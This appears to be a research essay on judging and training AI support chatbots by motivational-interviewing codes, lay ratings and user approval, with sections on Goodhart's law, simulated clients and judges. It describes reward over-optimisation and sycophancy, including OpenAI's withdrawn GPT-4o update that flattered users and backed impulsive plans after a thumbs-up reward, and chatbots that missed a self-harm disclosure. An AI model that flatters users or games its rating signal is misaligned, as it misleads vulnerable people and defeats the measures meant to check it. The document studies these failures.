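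No fixed reward for giving or withholding advice can suit everyone. Suppose 40% of the people who write such posts want advice and the rest want someone to listen. A model that learns never to give advice will give the wrong kind of reply to 40% of them, and one that always gives it will do so to 60%. The permission rule helps when people say what they want, but even then MITI 4.2.1 gives no credit for answering their question, whereas reflecting it back would improve the ratio of reflections to questions.

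Current chatbots usually seem to include advice. For *Therapeutic Functions in Large Language Model Responses to Emotional Disclosures*, Notsu, Ryan and colleagues (2026) wrote 54 messages that ranged from raw venting to practical requests, and gave each one to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two clinical coders found emotion-focused suggestions in 84.6% of the 162 replies and acknowledgement or validation in 89.5%.

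Only about 25 replies contained no such suggestion. If a third of the messages were pure venting, more than half of the replies to them must have included a suggestion. Many of these suggestions may have been gentle, and people who vent may not mind them. Notsu and colleagues wrote the messages themselves, so no real users could say what they had wanted.

Unlike someone replying to a forum post, a chatbot can ask whether the user wants advice before giving it. A question such as "Would you like some ideas, or would you rather just talk?" would count as seeking collaboration under MITI. It could help when the user's wishes are unclear, but it delays the answer when the user has already asked for advice, and it may seem mechanical if it comes up in every conversation.

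To test when it is worth asking users whether they want advice, developers could adapt an experiment from *Imposing Advice on Powerful People*, by Van Swol, Prahl and colleagues. Participants wrote about a personal problem and shared it online with a supposed peer who was working for the researchers. The peer gave advice after the participant had accepted an offer of it, after the participant had refused an offer, or without offering first. In a chatbot version, researchers could also record beforehand whether each participant wanted advice or a listener, and then ask which reply they preferred.

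## What happens when experts and lay people judge the same AI replies?

Experts and lay people often judge the same AI reply differently. In the study by Sun and colleagues, for example, lay evaluators found GPT-4's ordinary replies more empathetic, while MI experts thought the strategy-guided replies fitted MI better. This does not necessarily mean that experts and help-seekers would disagree. A lay person reading someone else's post lacks both the expert's knowledge of a coding scheme and the help-seeker's knowledge of what happened to her and what she hoped to hear.

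### Replies from a "friend" and a "therapist"

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, tested whether people notice when a chatbot agrees too readily with a user's view of events. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna 2,991 Reddit posts, about half venting and half asking for advice. The model answered each post three times, once with no special instruction, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist.

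The researchers coded nine behaviours, which fell into three groups. Soothe covers validating the user's feelings, calming them and affirming their worth. Reframe covers offering another interpretation, explaining a reaction in psychological terms and gently questioning the user's moral judgement. Endorse covers agreeing with the user about other people's motives or how things will turn out, agreeing about who is to blame, and intensifying the emotion.

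Suppose the man on the forum had written that his girlfriend must never have cared about him. The reply "It makes sense that the place feels empty" would be coded as soothing, "She may have left for reasons that had little to do with you" as reframing, and "She clearly never cared" as endorsing his belief. These codes come from research on how people regulate one another's emotions. MITI has no separate code for endorsement, and a coder using it might credit the last reply as a reflection because it restates what he said.

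Two language models coded all the replies. The table shows how many standard deviations each persona moved the scores from those of the uninstructed model.

| Persona | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

Friend replies stated other people's motives or future events as fact 13 percentage points more often than therapist replies did, and agreed about who was to blame 7 points more often. After the researchers adjusted for reply length, the gap in Endorse grew to 0.43 standard deviations, but the gap in Soothe was no longer reliable.

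Two annotators from a university's professional counselling programme then coded 60 replies. Separately, 94 American adults from Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, each read one post and its three replies without knowing that a model had written the replies. They looked for the same nine behaviours and rated each reply's helpfulness from 0 to 4.

On average, the lay raters gave friend replies 2.87, therapist replies 2.78 and uninstructed replies 2.73. In Chi and colleagues' preregistered test, the gap between friend and therapist replies fell within the half-point margin set for equivalence. The raters noticed some differences, since they guessed the persona correctly 48% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. But a majority of lay raters caught only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both experts had marked. Chi and colleagues conclude that preference-based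 evaluations have a blind spot.

### How large is the blind spot?

The detection rate for endorsement looks less unusual when compared with the results for the other behaviours. A rater who marked every behaviour as present would have a perfect detection rate, so the table also shows false alarms, where lay raters marked a behaviour that both experts had found absent.

| | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
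|---|---|---|---|
| Instances detected by the lay majority | 86% | 67% | 60% |
| False alarms | 41% | 20% | 14% |
| Detections minus false alarms | 45 points | 47 points | 46 points |
| Reliability of one lay rater (ICC) | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Agreement between the two experts (kappa) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Agreement between lay and expert averages (kappa) | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

Subtracting the false alarms leaves almost the same result for all three. As a group, the lay raters distinguished endorsing replies from others about as well as they distinguished soothing ones, but they were less inclined to say that endorsement was present. With only 30 instances, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%.

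The experts also had trouble agreeing on endorsement. Their kappa was 0.40, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64, which is about the same as the kappa of 0.41 between the lay average and the expert average. By the averaging formula given earlier, three lay raters with an individual reliability of 0.08 have a combined reliability of about 0.21, and the two experts together have about 0.57. Even if both groups were looking for the same thing, the expected correlation between their averages would be only √(0.21 × 0.57), or about 0.34. The observed kappa is a slightly different statistic and comes from a small sample, but it gives no sign that lay people mean something else by endorsement. We can be more confident that a single lay rating of endorsement, with a reliability of 0.08, is nearly worthless.

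The equal helpfulness ratings are also weak evidence that people cannot tell good support from bad. In the full set of replies, the friend and therapist personas differed in endorsement by only about 0.3 standard deviations. If endorsement and helpfulness correlated at 0.3, that difference would shift helpfulness ratings by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The persona that endorsed more also reframed less, so raters who valued both behaviours might have scored the two personas equally. Correlating each reply's Endorse score with its helpfulness rating would be a more direct test.

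We also don't know whether the therapist replies were better for anyone. Chi and colleagues did not measure effects on users, and they acknowledge that agreeing with someone can be right, for instance when that person has been treated unfairly. They worry about endorsement partly because of research on co-rumination, in which friends go over a problem together so often that they feel worse. One reply to one post cannot show that pattern. The 94 raters were also judging answers to strangers, so the people who wrote the posts might have rated the three replies differently.

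### Whose ratings come closest to the help-seeker's?

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) uses 50 conversations from each of four datasets in which one person describes a problem and another offers support. Three communication specialists, all co-authors, and three language models answered 21 questions about empathy across the four sets. Crowdworkers had answered the same questions. The researchers could check some of these judgements against those of the people who had received the replies.

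People wrote all the supportive replies, so the study compares types of judges rather than chatbots. It is relevant to MI because one of its four sets of questions, EPITOME, builds on MISC, and another draws partly on MI.

The median agreement between the crowd and the experts was a weighted kappa of 0.33 in the published table, but 0.20 in the discussion section. Agreement was highest, at 0.70, on whether a reply expressed warmth or concern, and only 0.14 on whether the supporter showed understanding by paraphrasing. MITI coders rate Empathy on understanding and try to ignore warmth, so lay ratings are least likely to match theirs on the quality Empathy is meant to measure.

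One supporter told a partner with a problem at work that everyone wishes things were different. The experts considered this dismissive because it turned a personal difficulty into a general one. One crowdworker agreed, but others took the remark as validation, encouragement to say more, or a sign of understanding. In 48% of the workplace conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding.

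The crowd also gave higher scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Kumar and colleagues call this "empathy inflation" and suggest that lay raters give supporters credit for good intentions. Northwestern University's announcement of the study's journal publication, *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026), reports that the models judged empathy "much better than their non-expert counterparts", which is true if the experts' answers are the standard.

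The order changes if the recipients' answers are the standard. In one dataset, the people who had described their problems also rated the replies on six questions, such as how much the reply made them feel understood or cared for.

| Who agreed with whom | Median weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Experts with one another, all 21 questions | 0.58 |
| Experts with a language model, all 21 questions | 0.60 |
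| Experts with the crowd, all 21 questions | 0.33 |
| Recipients with the crowd, six questions | 0.33 |
| Recipients with the experts, six questions | 0.11 |

The experts judged the replies by a fairly consistent standard. On the same six questions, every pair of experts agreed with a kappa between 0.39 and 0.69, so poor agreement among them does not explain the 0.11. Their standard had little to do with how the recipients felt.

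The experts' lower agreement with recipients may come partly from stricter scoring. Like the usual ICC, weighted kappa counts a constant difference in strictness as disagreement. If ratings on the seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 and the experts score every reply two points below the recipients, that difference alone would reduce a kappa of 0.33 to about 0.17. Kumar and colleagues similarly suggest that recipients and crowdworkers may both inflate their scores out of politeness, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

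Strictness cannot explain why the crowd reached only 0.33. Lay third parties predicted the recipients' judgements better than experts did, but still poorly, and this comparison used only 50 replies.

Lay and expert standards overlap when the difference between replies is clear enough. In a later study, *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) found that participants reliably recognised replies that met communication experts' criteria as expressing more empathy. A developer could therefore expect lay people to prefer a careful reply to a dismissive one, but not to agree with experts about which of two fairly good drafts is better.

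### The kind of reply that third parties like

Lay readers generally like what language models write. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, cite two reviews that compared AI and human replies on measures such as empathy. All 19 effect sizes favoured AI in one review, and 13 of 15 studies did in the other. They also cite evidence that people rate a reply as less empathic when they believe an AI wrote it. The lay raters in Chi and colleagues' study were not told when an AI had written a reply, whereas people who open a chatbot know that an AI is replying.

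In the paper's first study, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and human writers with a background in psychology answered 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Independent raters gave the human replies an average empathy score of 3.71 and the models' replies averages of 4.14 to 4.20. GPT-4 Turbo's replies averaged 234 words, the same as the human replies, and the other two models wrote less, so longer replies don't explain the models' higher scores.

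The researchers then had annotators mark each reply for ten "tactics". The last column of the table shows the MITI 4.2.1 code each tactic would probably receive.

| Tactic | Share of AI replies that used it | Probable MITI 4.2.1 code |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 97–100% | Simple or Complex Reflection |
| Validation | 90–96% | Mostly no code |
| Information | 94% (GPT-4 Turbo), 88% (Qwen2.5) | Giving Information |
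| Advice | 89–99% | Persuade, or Persuade with Permission |
| Questioning | 1–11% | Question |
| Self-disclosure | 0% | Mostly no code |

A MITI coder would therefore give the well-liked replies mixed scores. Their reflection-to-question ratio would be extremely high because they contain hardly any questions, but nearly all of them give advice. That advice would count against them unless the coder treated the post as a request for it. In a second study with newer versions of the models, fewer replies gave advice (55% to 81%).

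The models also used the tactics in much the same order. A typical AI reply paraphrases and validates, then gives advice and information. It may open with a short expression of emotion. A reply to the man on the forum might read, "I'm so sorry. You're still living as if there were two of you, and it makes sense that the bed feels too big. You could try cooking smaller meals." This pattern fitted 88% to 92% of the AI replies and 61% of the human ones. Longer versions fitted 83% to 90% of the AI replies and accounted for most of the text in each. In a separate sample, the longer versions fitted 60% to 83%.

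Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that the template explains the models' success, but the evidence is indirect. The human writers also relied heavily on paraphrasing and advice, and most of their replies fitted the short pattern but did not receive the same scores. The models may instead have chosen better words. Comparing scores for AI replies that do and do not follow the template would help separate these explanations.

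People may also like a template less the more they see it. A third-party rater may see it a few times, whereas someone who talks to a chatbot every evening will see it in nearly every message. The young adults who complained about generic crisis texts had used the services they were criticising.

### When users rate a chatbot that follows MI

*A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot for Moving Smokers* (Ali, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) reports both MI codes for the conversations and ratings from the participants. The chatbot, MIBot, runs on GPT-4o with a long prompt that the team revised repeatedly with MI clinicians. The 106 participants smoked at least five cigarettes a day, and most had little confidence that they could quit. Each chatted with MIBot once, typically for about 19 minutes.

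GPT-4o also coded the transcripts under MISC. The team compared the results with its codes for 259 human counselling sessions, the same sessions that Kim and colleagues used to set the thresholds for *PAIR-SAFE*.

| Measure | Weaker human sessions | Stronger human sessions | MIBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-consistent share of counsellor utterances | 48% | 92% | 98% |
| Reflections per question | 0.7 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
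| Change talk as a share of change and sustain talk | 23% | 53% | 59% |

MIBot thus scored higher for MI consistency than good human counsellors. Its users then filled in the CARE questionnaire, which patients use to rate a clinician's empathy. MIBot averaged 42 out of 50, and 11% of users gave it full marks. In a 2015 study by Bikker and colleagues, nurses averaged 46, and 48% of patients gave them full marks.

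MIBot therefore had high adherence but lower perceived empathy than human clinicians. This does not show that adherence made it seem less empathic. The nurses' patients were different people in a different study, and they had met a person, possibly one they already knew. Like the patients in the GP study, they may have been reluctant to criticise. Bikker and colleagues' figures also do not show how closely the nurses followed MI. Even so, given this comparison, a 98% adherence score cannot be taken as a sign that users will feel as well understood as they do with a good nurse.

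Users rated MIBot poorly on showing interest in them as whole people and on helping them make a plan. Ali and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may lack emotional intelligence or skill at collaborating. The poor score for planning could also result from the clinicians' advice that planning too early can drive people away from change. Because of that advice, MIBot was instructed to wait until the user was voicing less sustain talk. Some smokers may have wanted a plan sooner, which would be another case of experts wanting less direction than help-seekers do.

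Users' ratings also varied with the question asked. In the survey after the chat, 92% said they had enjoyed the experience, but only 66% found it helpful, so at least a quarter enjoyed a conversation that they did not find helpful. Users' average confidence that they could quit rose from 2.8 to 4.5 out of 10 a week later. However, the study had no control group, and some rise was likely anyway because the team had mostly selected people with low confidence.

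The adherence figures also have weaknesses. The same model wrote and coded the counsellor's side. The automatic coder agreed fairly well with four human annotators on ten transcripts (kappa 0.68), but it counted all questions as MI-consistent, whereas the standard MISC formula counts only open ones. Automatic coders can also differ greatly. For the same stronger human sessions, Ali and colleagues' coder found an average of 2.3 reflections per question, while the Judge in *PAIR-SAFE* found 0.88. Different coding rules may explain part of this gap, but the gap makes any fixed threshold for an automatic score hard to defend.

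Expert coders and users both judged the physical activity chatbot in *GPTCoach* favourably. Trained human coders applied MITI 4 to its conversations with 16 users and gave it MI-consistent or neutral codes 93% of the time, a higher share than GPT-4 received without the coaching design. The users felt supported, were comfortable sharing concerns and found its guidance personal and practical. Because they all used the same chatbot, the study cannot show whether they would have liked one with worse MITI codes less. The 93% shows that the chatbot rarely broke MI's rules, but it includes neutral behaviour and so does not measure how often the chatbot used MI's skills.

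### Do professionals prefer replies revised to fit MITI?

Experts who do not apply the codes can also judge whether replies that score better on them are better replies. Kim and colleagues asked 60 mental health professionals to rate replies before and after *PAIR-SAFE* revised them. Each professional saw the conversation so far and a single reply. Average scores rose from 4.09 to 4.37 for empathy, from 4.03 to 4.43 for safety, and from 2.92 to 3.43 for actionability, meaning how far a reply gives the person something to act on. Scores for improper medical advice did not change significantly.

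A clinician on the research team compared 48 original replies with their revisions and judged 30 revisions better, 10 worse and 8 not meaningfully different. The revisions were often less directive and more affirming, but some replaced an open question with a supportive statement, which left the client less room to talk about reasons for change.

These results support MITI as a guide to what professionals like, at least on average. They also suggest that developers should not assume every revision is an improvement, since the clinician judged that more than a third of those examined were not. This judgment is limited evidence because it comes from one co-author, and experts disagree a lot.

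### Who judged in each study

The table separates the people who received the replies from lay third parties and experts. A dash means the findings described here include no judgements from that group.

| Study | Who wrote the replies | Recipients or users | Lay third parties | Experts or expert codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi and colleagues | GPT-5.6 | – | 94 adults rated friend and therapist replies about equally helpful | Two annotators agreed moderately on endorsement |
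| Sun and colleagues | GPT-4 | – | 55 evaluators found the standard replies more empathetic | MI experts found the guided replies closer to MI |
| Kumar and colleagues | People | Ratings of 50 replies, closer to the crowd's than to the experts' | Crowdworkers scored higher than experts | Three specialists agreed fairly well |
| Gueorguieva and colleagues | Models and people | – | Raters found AI replies more empathic | – |
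| Ali and colleagues | GPT-4o | 106 smokers gave 42 out of 50 for empathy | – | Automatic coding: 98% MI-consistent |
| *GPTCoach* | GPT-4 | 16 users felt supported | – | Trained coders: 93% MI-consistent or neutral |
| Zeng and Nakano | Schema-guided system | 192 people tested it | – | Replies followed MI principles |
| Kim and colleagues | Several models | – (simulated) | – | 60 professionals and one clinician mostly favoured the revisions |

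Only Kumar and colleagues had all three groups judge the same replies, and people wrote those replies. For AI replies, the data closest to a direct test come from MIBot. Ali and colleagues have released the coded transcripts with each smoker's answers about empathy, so anyone can check whether the conversations with better codes felt more empathic. The share of MI-consistent utterances will probably be little help, since it was close to 98% in almost every conversation. The share of change talk varied far more between smokers, so it is better for testing whether a conversation that succeeds by MI's own standard also leaves the person feeling understood.

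## What can go wrong when a model is trained toward expert codes?

A developer who selects or rewards replies by an expert code uses that code as a proxy for what help-seekers would prefer. If the link between the two is weak, the score rises much faster than preference does. A more serious risk is over-optimisation, which happens when a developer optimises a proxy so far that what it stands for stops improving or gets worse.

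### The arithmetic of a weak proxy

Suppose a model writes 16 replies to the same message and the developer keeps the one with the highest code score. Assume that score and preference are jointly normal with correlation r, so that both follow bell curves and average preference rises in a straight line with the score. The highest of 16 independent draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The expected gain in preference is then

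r × 1.77 standard deviations.

Choosing a reply by its score does not improve the other influences on preference, because they are unrelated to the score. At r = 0.3, the score rises by 1.77 standard deviations and preference by 0.53. The last column of the table gives the approximate chance that the help-seeker would prefer the chosen reply to a new, unselected one.

| Correlation (r) | Gain in code score | Gain in preference | Chance of being preferred |
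|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.77 | 0.18 | 55% |
| 0.3 | 1.77 | 0.53 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 74% |
| 1.0 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 94% |

The value of 0.3 is illustrative. It is close to the correlation of 0.29 between patients and raters in the GP study, but those raters scored consultations with different doctors. A developer needs the correlation across several replies to one message, which nobody seems to have measured.

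Each additional reply adds less. With 64 replies, the best code score is about 2.34 standard deviations above average, and the gain in preference at r = 0.3 is 0.70, which is 0.17 more than with 16 replies.

Under these assumptions, a weak proxy is inefficient but not harmful, because the chosen reply is on average better than a random one as long as r is positive. This depends on preference rising linearly with the score, however high the score is.

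### Why the link can break at high scores

Developers can estimate the correlation between expert scores and help-seekers' preferences only from existing replies, few of which have extreme scores. One reflection may reassure a distressed person that the supporter is listening, but a sixth in a row may sound repetitive. If most existing replies contain one or two reflections, the data will show the benefit of the first but little about the effect of a sixth.

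As an invented example, suppose replies with a code score x standard deviations above the average have an average preference of 0.1 + 0.3x − 0.1x², also in standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, the correlation between score and preference is still 0.3, so a researcher who calculated only that could not tell this curve from a straight line with the same correlation.

| Code score (x) | Preference if the link is a straight line | Preference if the link is curved |
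|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1.20 | −0.30 |

If the curve holds, picking the best of 16 replies would still help, but the gain would be 0.29 instead of 0.53. It would hardly ever find a reply that scores 4, because only about one in 30,000 ordinary replies scores that high. Reinforcement learning changes what the model ordinarily writes, so it could lead the model to produce such replies every time. Help-seekers would then like its replies less than the ones it wrote before training. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

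Models can go outside the range of human behaviour. After the revisions in *PAIR-SAFE*, one model made 5.6 reflections per question, while the same Judge had counted 0.88 in high-quality human sessions. A threshold or correlation based on those sessions is weak evidence of how people react to a ratio about six times as high.

Bad counselling can also score highly. When Zhu and colleagues prompted one model to persuade and confront smokers, between 65% and 68% of its reflections were still complex, well above the 50% that MITI rates as good. They warn that the share of complex reflections and the reflection-to-question ratio may not rise steadily with counselling quality.

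It is reasonable to predict that over-optimising a model for MI codes would make help-seekers dislike it, but no experiment appears to have tested this. To do so, researchers would have to increase the training in steps and ask real help-seekers to compare the resulting versions.

### Which failures have researchers observed?

The closest evidence comes from chatbots that were not trained toward expert codes. In *When Seekers Are Hard to Help*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked eight experienced counselling professionals to play difficult help-seekers, based on people they had met in practice. Each professional talked to three of eight Chinese chatbots without knowing which they were, rated the conversations and gave a 45-minute interview. Seven of the chatbots specialised in emotional support, and one was a general-purpose model.

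**Stock reflections (observed, but not traced to MI codes).** The professionals complained of template-like phrasing, repeated validation and too much agreement. In one published conversation, the professional says that the chatbot does not understand how desperate she is. It apologises, promises to solve the problem step by step and suggests deep breathing. When she later mentions cutting her arm for relief, it apologises for a question that might cause discomfort and asks what else might soothe her. The reply sounds supportive but misses the self-harm, the most important thing she disclosed.

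Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, in *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, found a similar rigidity in models prompted to use cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to examine unhelpful thoughts. Seven peer counsellors tried such prompts on themselves in 110 sessions over 18 months, and three licensed psychologists reviewed 27 simulated sessions. The models kept classifying quite different thoughts as "black-and-white thinking". Iftikhar and colleagues call this "high treatment fidelity but low clinical flexibility", and a fidelity score alone would not detect the inflexibility. The models dated from the GPT-3 to GPT-4 era and were only prompted to use CBT, so newer models trained on MI codes might behave differently.

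**Routine requests for permission (argued).** Because MITI rewards asking for permission, a model could raise its score by asking every time, even when the person has just asked "What should I do?" The coding rules clearly create this incentive, but none of these studies reports a model that learned to do this.

**Withheld advice.** This risk is argued rather than observed. The professionals reported the opposite problem, that many chatbots offered a little empathy and then advised too soon. A penalty for unrequested advice would probably improve those chatbots at first, but if training continued until the model hardly advised at all, it would fail people who had asked for help.

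Yang and colleagues give an example of how a model would need to change course when a client says its approach isn't helping. A simulated client is caught between his mother and his wife, who disagree about childcare. GPT-5.4 asks him what he finds most exhausting. When he asks how that question is useful, GPT-5.4 admits that it wasn't much use and suggests words he could say to each of them. In a similar conversation, GPT-4o keeps recommending that the client listen to both sides after he has said that this does not help. GPT-5.4 gets no credit for changing course under MITI behaviour counts.

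**Motivational interviewing (MI) where there is no ambivalence (argued).** Zhu and colleagues built a simulated smoker that ends the conversation unless the counsellor has drawn out at least one reason to quit and one reason not to within ten turns. This makes sense for smoking, but a model trained against clients like this could learn to look for reasons for and against a change in every conversation, including one with a bereaved man who has nothing to decide. Zhu and colleagues limit their claims to smoking and to one task within MI, but a developer who reused the simulator elsewhere would carry over the assumption that the client is ambivalent.

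**One school's norms for everyone.** *CARE-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) evaluated six models with questionnaires from outside MI. One questionnaire rewards confrontation, defined as helping clients notice their own contradictions. Most of the models scored poorly because they avoided this and kept up what Wang and colleagues call "surface-level harmony". MITI treats confrontation as a fault, but its definition is harsher, so a counsellor could tactfully point out a contradiction without penalty. But a model trained to stay well away from MITI's Confront code would probably also avoid the challenges that other professionals want. It would then apply one school's preference to millions of people who never chose that school. This harm is inferred from the observed conflict between the two standards.

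**Averaged labels can hide disagreement (observed in the labels, argued for the model).** Jafari and colleagues point out that an average of conflicting scores may match no expert's judgement. Training on that average rewards whatever raises it, which need not be a compromise between the experts. Suppose that adding "I'm an AI, not a professional" raises one psychiatrist's score by two points, lowers another's by one because it sounds cold, and leaves a third's unchanged. The average rises by a third of a point, so the model learns to add the sentence for everyone. The developer has then settled the disagreement in the first psychiatrist's favour, and may not know that it existed.

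### When models play both the client and the judge

Human help-seekers could reveal these failures, but developers often replace them with models. In a closed loop, one model writes the counsellor's messages, a second plays the client and a third scores the conversation. The developer then trains the counsellor model to get higher scores. If the client and scoring models reflect the same mistaken idea of good counselling, the counsellor model learns it too, and nothing in the loop exposes the mistake.

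Zhu and colleagues show how much the result depends on the simulated client. They used GPT-5.2 for the counsellors, the clients and the MITI global ratings. The clients' profiles were based on 83 real smokers who had talked to MIBot, the smoking chatbot described earlier. An ordinary simulated client had its whole profile from the start, whereas a client in the new system, Evoke-Sim, revealed its motives gradually and only in response to suitable questions. The table shows how often the client committed to a next step.

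| Counsellor | Ordinary simulated client | Evoke-Sim client |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted to persuade and confront | 89% | 0% |
| MIBot | 94% | 23% |
| MI-Evoke, designed for this task | 100% | 99% |

The ordinary clients were evidently too easy to persuade. Even the bad counsellor got higher MITI scores with them. Given the same instructions, it scored 3.94 out of 5 for Cultivating Change Talk with ordinary clients and 1.06 with Evoke-Sim.

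Zhu and colleagues conclude that Evoke-Sim distinguishes good counselling from bad more effectively. It does separate the three counsellors, but its rules largely determine their order. When the counsellor breaks MI principles, the client must refuse or argue against change, so the confrontational counsellor had almost no way to succeed. MI-Evoke also had access to the signals that Evoke-Sim used to track the client's progress, which a counsellor would not have with real smokers. The results show which counsellor best satisfies a client that behaves as MI theory predicts, so they cannot confirm the theory.

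The simulated clients also introduced facts that were not in the visible part of their profile in 55% of turns with the ordinary method and 47% with Evoke-Sim, compared with 7% for the real smokers. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers extracted each real smoker's profile from that person's own conversation. Still, a counsellor trained on these clients would spend much of its time responding to invented circumstances.

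Yang and colleagues tested 17 chatbots with simulated clients, some cooperative and others resistant, vague or likely to become more upset. A language model, Qwen3-Max, scored the conversations from 1 to 5. GPT-5.4, the best system overall, scored 4.88 for improving the mood of cooperative clients but only 1.52 with the difficult ones. Developers who test only with cooperative clients will therefore learn little about how a chatbot copes with someone who is angry or barely answers.

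Yang and colleagues had different models play the difficult clients opposite the same chatbot, SoulChat2.0. Its helpfulness score was 1.96 when GPT-4o played the client and 1.08 when a small Llama model did. That gap is about as large as the one between the best and worst of all 17 chatbots, which scored from 1.12 to 2.02 with the standard difficult client. A ranking of chatbots could therefore depend heavily on which model plays the client.

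The judge was not a reliable substitute for the professionals either, and it agreed with them least on the qualities that matter most to a help-seeker. Across the eight chatbots that both scored, the rank correlation between their scores was 0.76 for avoiding repetition but only 0.28 for empathy, 0.23 for helpfulness and 0.09 for improving mood. These estimates are imprecise because there were only eight chatbots and each score from the professionals came from only three conversations. Yang and colleagues also explain that the judge gave every system such a low mood score that it could hardly rank them.

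The automatic system may also have scored too harshly, or its clients may have been too difficult. After playing difficult help-seekers themselves, the professionals gave Doubao, the general-purpose model, 3.67 for improving mood, while the automatic system gave it 1.14. A developer who trained a model to satisfy the system's clients might be preparing it for a kind of help-seeker who is very rare in practice.

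More careful simulation reduces these problems but does not remove them. For *CARE-Bench*, ten psychologists talked to 500 simulated clients based on published cases and wrote an average of five rules for each client to make it more realistic. Two professionals then rated a sample. The rules improved every aspect of the simulation, but the clients still scored about 4.1 out of 7 for challenging the counsellor, the lowest of the six ratings.

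GPT-4o then scored the counselling. Wang and colleagues report an average consistency of 0.72 with two psychologists who rated 100 of the conversations, but do not specify in the main paper how they calculated it. The questionnaires included the Working Alliance Inventory and the Barrett-Lennard empathy scale, which clients usually fill in themselves, but neither GPT-4o nor the psychologists had been the client. High agreement between them is therefore evidence about how outsiders judge a conversation and does not measure a help-seeker's experience.

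### When users' approval becomes the target

Rewarding user approval instead of expert codes has the same problem, because approval is a proxy for lasting benefit. If the two correlate at 0.3 and their relationship stays linear, choosing the most approved of 16 replies raises approval by 1.77 standard deviations but benefit by only 0.53.

Immediate ratings may be misleading because people often approve of agreement. Suppose the bereaved woman in the earlier example writes that friends who cared would have visited by now. The reply "You deserve better friends than that" may comfort her, and she may give it a thumbs-up. She may be less pleased by a reply that mentions Ana's weekly messages, although it gives her a reason to answer them. A model trained on her immediate reactions would learn to give the first reply, and the harm would appear weeks later, too late for the ratings to reflect it.

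Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a seriously sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of releasing it. The updated model flattered users and supported their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI said the following month that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the main reward that limited sycophancy. Small-scale tests had suggested that users liked the update, but some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

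OpenAI had made several changes at once, so the episode does not show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. But it is better evidence than we have for most of the dangers of expert codes, because it happened in a widely used product. It also shows why developers cannot simply replace experts with users. Users' reactions favoured releasing the update, but the experts' unease, which OpenAI had not measured formally, turned out to be justified.

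In *Prioritizing Therapeutic Alignment Over Simulated Artificial Intelligence Empathy*, Anvari and Wehbe argue that constant agreement can amount to colluding with a delusion or another harmful belief. They propose judging chatbots by how accurately they refer people to clinical care instead of by how empathetic users find them. This is a position paper and reports no experiment. Its example is Tessa, an eating-disorder chatbot that gave dangerous weight-loss tips after its operators added generative AI, but the paper does not show that training on approval caused this. Accurate referral is also too narrow a goal for the many people who are lonely or grieving and do not need a clinician.

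Expert codes do not necessarily protect against sycophancy. MITI has no separate code for endorsing a user's belief, and lay raters often miss such endorsement too. Yang and colleagues cite research by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) in which training language models to be warm could make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Rewarding empathy might therefore make a model agree with users more, whether experts or users supply the scores. Rewarding simulated users' emotion scores, as in *RLVER*, could have the same effect, since agreeing may be the easiest way to raise them.

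### OpenAI's use of clinicians' ratings

OpenAI has since relied more on professional judgement. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and gave at least 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a further update on October 3. More than 170 mental health experts helped OpenAI improve how ChatGPT recognises distress, responds to it and directs people to other help. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that responses falling short of the desired behaviour became 65% to 80% less common.

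The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that compliance on OpenAI's own tests rose from 27% to 92% for prompts related to psychosis and from 77% to 91% for those related to suicide. On emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the chatbot, OpenAI scored its August model 0.507 and its October model 0.976. If these are shares of acceptable responses, failures fell by about 95%. OpenAI cautions that error rates on its tests do not represent average use.

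Compliance here means following OpenAI's written guides to ideal behaviour. A model trained to follow these guides should do well on a test of whether it does, so the scores show that the training worked as OpenAI intended. The scores don't show whether users were better off unless the guides correctly describe what helps them.

The experts did not always agree about that. The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025) reports that the experts who rated the model's responses agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Percentage agreement does not correct for chance, so this may not be better than the psychiatrists' agreement in the Stanford study, even though it looks higher. The table converts the reported range to kappa, assuming each expert judged only whether a response was acceptable.

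| Share of responses that each expert accepts | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa at 71% agreement | Kappa at 77% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.09 | 0.28 |

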